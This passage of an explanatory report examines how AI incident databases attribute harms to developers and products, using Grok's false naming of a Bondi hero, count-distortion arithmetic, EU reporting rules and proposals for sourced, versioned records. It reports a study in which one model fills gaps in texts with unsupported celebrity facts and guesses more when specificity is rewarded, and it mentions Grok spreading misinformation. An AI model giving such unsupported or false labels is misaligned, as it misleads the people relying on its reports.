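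- the alleged developer, which built, trained or supplied the AI system
- the alleged deployer, which chose, operated, authorised or deliberately used it
- the people or things harmed, or nearly harmed
- the systems involved, such as Grok or "chatbots".

The guide tells editors to name a developer only if a source does, and not to guess OpenAI or Google because of how the output looks or because the company's products are widely used. If the developer is unknown, editors can enter a class such as "generative AI developers" or leave the name out. Some older records don't follow this rule. The AI Incident Database still has a page for *unknown generative ai tools*, the kind of placeholder that the guide now asks editors to replace.

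*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated database. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI.
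2. GPT-4o mini filters out events that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) or neither. The models repeat this for individual articles, and the most common label wins.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles by different outlets.
4. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

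In late November 2026, the OECD site listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards. The OECD warns that it doesn't independently verify the information.

The AI Incident Database has actor fields for Grok's Bondi error, but the OECD's entry, *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack*, shows no field for a developer or deployer and names xAI only in its machine-written summary. A wrong name in that summary would be harder to notice, because there is no separate field to compare it with. Dates are easier to check. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) is dated 11 May, but its summary says the outage happened on 11 June, so a reader can tell that something is wrong.

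### What a wrong name would change in one entry

The AI Incident Database lists Grok's Bondi error as Incident 1307, with three news reports attached. An editor could have entered ChatGPT and OpenAI by mistake.

| Part of the record | Correct entry | Entry with the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| System in the title | Grok | ChatGPT |
| Company page that lists the incident | xAI | OpenAI |
| Company whose count rises by one | xAI | OpenAI |
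| Company that editors would look to for a response | xAI | OpenAI |
| People harmed | Ahmed al Ahmed and others | The same |
| Type of risk | False or misleading information | The same |
| Main cause | AI, unintentional | The same |

A model assigned the last two labels, and both would still be right if the entry named the wrong company. An audit that checked only the categories would therefore miss the error. The "main cause" label records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, but not which AI.

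The real entry has a smaller problem. In August 2026, its summary line listed "Grok" and "Social media platforms" alongside xAI among the parties that had "developed and deployed" the system. Under the October guide, a product such as Grok belongs in the systems field. The AI Incident Database also splits some products between records. Its *xAI* page links to records for "xAI Grok" and "Anthropic Claude", while its *Grok* page links to one for "Claude". Someone who counts incidents under only one of a product's names will miss some.

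Incident counts per company would be hard to interpret even if every name were right. xAI's page includes a complaint about gas turbines at a data centre, which is unrelated to anything Grok wrote. It also includes a Russian disinformation campaign that affected ten chatbots, so the same incident appears on several developers' pages. The database lists xAI as a developer in another incident, involving fake images of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but the short description mentions only the platform X and a Google watermark. The attached reports may well support the listing, but a reader of the company page can't tell which one does.

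Wrong names distort small companies' counts most. Suppose company A has $T_A$ real incidents and company B has $T_B$, and editors credit a share $e_A$ of A's incidents to B and a share $e_B$ of B's to A. The recorded count for B is:

$$O_B = T_B(1 - e_B) + T_A e_A$$

If company A has 200 incidents, company B has 10, and 5% of each company's incidents are attributed to the other, B's count is 9.5 + 10 = 19.5, almost double the true figure. A's count falls by less than 5%, to 190.5. If incidents are instead misattributed only to the better-known company, as overshadowing would suggest, the smaller company looks safer than it is. If 20% of B's incidents were attributed to A, B would have 8 and A would have 202.

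Regulators may not rely much on such counts. The OECD built its monitor to inform policy, but its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and naming the wrong company would make little difference to those. The error would matter more to an authority deciding which company to investigate. Even then, a count isn't a measure of risk. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that counts combine how often people report incidents, how widely people use a system and how often it does harm.

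Counts also depend on what a database accepts. According to the monitor's written reasoning in OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), an outage on 19 July fitted its definition. Six days later, according to the reasoning in OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), a similar outage had caused no harm as defined. The AI Incident Database excludes ordinary outages, however many users they affect.

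The effect on who responds is probably small too, because companies seldom respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Editors began recording official responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then had received one. Many incidents in which a major technology company was both developer and deployer had few responses or none. A company wrongly named in an entry would have more reason to reply, if only to deny involvement.

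Richards and colleagues sorted the incidents by the database's developer and deployer fields, after light cleaning. They didn't check the names against the news reports, so their study can't show how many of the names were wrong.

### Filling a gap from memory

When an article doesn't name the company, a model filling in the incident record may supply a name from its training. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested a similar problem with facts about people. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 well-known public figures, and asked three models to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only the text. If the text gave no evidence, the right label was "cannot determine". For comparison, they also used the same texts with made-up names.

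GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading a text that said she liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. It gave a famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used that person's name than when it used a made-up one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never assigned any of these three labels this way, although they recognised most of the names.

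When the text contradicted a model's memory, every model followed the text. If the text called the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, the models used that description. The problem arose only when the text left something out, which is common in early news reports.

Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. A fact-checker who looked up Sheryl Crow would accept "entertainer". But the label conflates two people if the text is about someone else with that name, and it misrepresents the text even if the text is about the singer.

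Changes to the instructions also raised the excess for occupation, by 8.7 points with a warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators and by 12.4 with a promised bonus for giving a specific label. This is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess when guessing is rewarded. A database that requires a name in every developer field could have the same effect.

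Wang and Song stopped the behaviour completely either by reminding the model that the person might share a name with a celebrity and wasn't that celebrity, or by replacing the name with a placeholder. When the text did indicate a gender, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy in reporting it from 85.9% to 77.7%.

The experiment didn't include developers or AI products, so the 17 points are not an error rate for incident records. A model's memory may also be less reliable for those records. It can link Grok to its developer, but if an article mentions only "a chatbot", the model has no product name to go on and could easily guess the most famous company. A database could still use placeholders for checking by having a model extract the developer twice, once from the original article and once with the product's name hidden. If the developer is missing from the second answer, the article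 probably doesn't identify it, and an editor needs to find another source.

### Classifying incidents by type

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, measured how well models sort incidents into types of security risk. Three open models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or "out of scope". Human reviewers then checked samples of the results.

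Precision, the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there, was 93% for two categories, including prompt injection, where hidden or hostile instructions take over a model. It was 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", a narrow class of attacks on the databases that some AI systems search. The incidents misfiled there often belonged in a neighbouring category about poisoned data.

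The 13% figure measures how incidents were categorised, not whether the right actor was named. An incident can have the wrong category but the right company, or the reverse. Company names may be easier to get right, because articles often state them, while a model has to interpret the event to choose between overlapping categories.

The precision figures don't cover news-based records either, because all 323 manual checks used security records, which read like technical notices. No precision checks were done on the 342 incidents from a database of news stories about AI harms, which are the closest match to the entries discussed above.

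Lambros and Wilson corrected their totals for these errors. In simplified form, they estimated the true number by multiplying the recorded number by precision and dividing by recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. For a category with 100 records, 13% precision and 50% recall, the estimate is 100 × 0.13 / 0.5 = 26. Anyone who published company counts could make a similar correction, but would first have to measure how often each company's name is wrong. They could do this with the procedure Lambros and Wilson used to build their answer key, in which a reviewer reads the incident and chooses a label before seeing what the models chose.

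### What the EU requires in reports and logs

Companies that build and run AI systems have information that journalists lack, so their reports could name the system more precisely. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office.

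*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules for these reports. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise.

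Sidhu and colleagues report that a European Commission template asks for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. They don't make clear whether these fields are in the Commission's template for high-risk systems or its template for general-purpose models. A product's software version may not identify the model inside it. For example, a hospital's scheduling tool could stay at version 4.2 while its supplier switches to a new language model.

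Under the template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report covers the root cause. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further by calling for the chain of events that led to the incident and the model involved. It doesn't seem to require an exact version string.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For most of them, it specifies the purposes of the logs, such as tracing risks, but not what each entry must contain. A company could probably comply without recording the exact model version behind every output. If several agents took part, the log would also need to include the input each one received, because models are worse at finding the agent at fault without that information.

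Grok's Bondi answer would probably not have counted as a serious incident, because naming the wrong hero doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports of serious incidents go to different parts of the EU system, and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. Outsiders therefore can't use them to correct a name in a public database. California's law on advanced AI models covers even fewer incidents and doesn't require reports to be published either.

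### How a wrong entry spreads

A wrong name in a database can reach readers who never see the original news report. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a script in which a language model reads incident records, picks out those that fit a question and estimates how many cases of harm each one describes. They used it to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, it found 12 matching records in the AI Incident Database and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

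Six of the 12 records described individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts based on wider evidence, so most of the estimated cases probably came from a few records. The script's total doesn't depend on the company, but if someone used the same method to compare companies, one wrong name on a composite record could shift thousands of cases from one company to another.

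A correction may not reach the original entry. The OECD monitor writes each summary when it adds the event, and it collects related articles for only four days. It is likely to treat a later article as a separate event. If a newspaper named the wrong chatbot and published a correction a week later, the monitor could record two incidents, one for each company.

Finding the same name in both databases is weak confirmation, because both start from news reports and may have used the same articles. A chatbot that searches the web could find the two entries and cite them as if they were independent. One wrong record on a company's page could also make models more likely to accept other wrong ones, as in the experiment with French suppliers.

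Merging names can spread an error quickly across incident records. The AI Incident Database has a tool that suggests pairs of similar names, which an editor can combine into one entity. The change applies to every incident that used either name, and editors can't reverse it through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that similar names don't prove that two entities are the same, and tell them not to merge a company with its product or a parent company with its subsidiary.

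### A record that makes errors easier to find

A better record would keep the facts about each actor separate and give the source of each fact. The table does this for the Bondi case.

| Field | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | 1307 | AI Incident Database | Assigned |
| Developer | xAI | Attached news reports | Established |
| Deployer | xAI, through Grok's replies on X | Attached news reports | Established |
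| Operator in one exchange | An X user who supplied the fake article | Information Age | Reported |
| Product | Grok | Attached news reports | Established |
| Exact version | Blank | xAI would have to supply it | Unknown |
| Person Grok named | Edward Crabtree | Attached news reports | Established as false |
| Person who did it | Ahmed al Ahmed | Australia's home affairs minister | Established |

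Each company, product and incident needs a permanent identifying number, so that a different name doesn't create a second record. "Grok" and "xAI Grok" would share a number. When two records are merged, the old number should still lead to the surviving record, as it does in the AI Incident Database.

**Version strings.** Atherton and McGregor note that a system named in 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026. Wang and Song recorded the identifiers that the providers' services used, such as "claude-sonnet-5-5-medium", which includes the reasoning setting. An incident record should take this string from the software that runs the model, because models often can't identify their own version. It should also include the date and time, since a company can change a model's behaviour on its servers without changing the model's name.

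Incident records would be easier to check if each field had its own source, because a list of articles at the bottom of an entry doesn't show which one identifies the developer. With a source beside the developer's name, a reader could check xAI's link to the Maduro images in a minute or two. A status such as "established" or "reported" would also help. One scheme for labelling the causes of incidents already marks each label as "known" or "potential", according to Sidhu and colleagues.

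The AI Incident Database's deployer field can list both the company that offers a chatbot and the person who misuses it. In a case about abusive images made with Grok, the database lists xAI as the developer and "Grok users" as deployers. A separate operator field would distinguish the person giving the instructions from the company running the service. This distinction matters for Grok's Bondi answers because, in at least one case, a user had supplied the false name.

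Incident records should have a visible correction history. If an editor changes a developer from OpenAI to xAI, the record should show the old name, the date, the reason and the new source, so that anyone who copied the old name can find out it was wrong. Entries in the AI Incident Database link to their history, and the guide tells editors to correct errors openly. Researchers also need to note when they downloaded the data, because merging two records can change a company's count even if no new incident has occurred.

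None of this prevents a mistake when every news report names the wrong system, but it makes the mistake easier to trace and to fix everywhere at once.

### The cost, and systems that nobody can name yet

Checking the actors in the OECD monitor's 19,438 entries would take about 3,240 hours at ten minutes an entry. The OECD gives two figures for its daily intake, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards, so checking new entries would take between 1.7 and 5 hours a day. Automatic detectors could reduce this time, although many of their warnings would be false. Editors could also start with the entries that accuse a named company of serious harm.

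More detailed logs raise privacy concerns because they may contain users' conversations. An operator field could also expose private individuals, so it should usually hold a description such as "X user" instead of a name. Companies may be reluctant to share exact versions, and an outside editor can't force them to.

A stronger objection is that the people who first report an incident often can't identify the system. A journalist may know that a scammer used a cloned voice but not which company's software produced it. If a database required a developer, a version and a source for every entry, it would miss many incidents or add them too late to warn anyone.

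The fields therefore have to allow "unknown", and the entry has to be published without the name. This does less harm than it might seem, because people could act on what had happened without knowing whose software was involved. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for a response and for new laws.

Blank developer fields bias comparisons between companies. A chatbot that posts under its own name on X is easy to identify, whereas an image generator run on a home computer may leave no trace of its maker. The chatbot's company will therefore have a more complete incident count and look worse. Publishing the number of incidents with no known developer next to the company counts would at least show readers how much is missing, and would be more accurate than filling the blanks with the most likely name.
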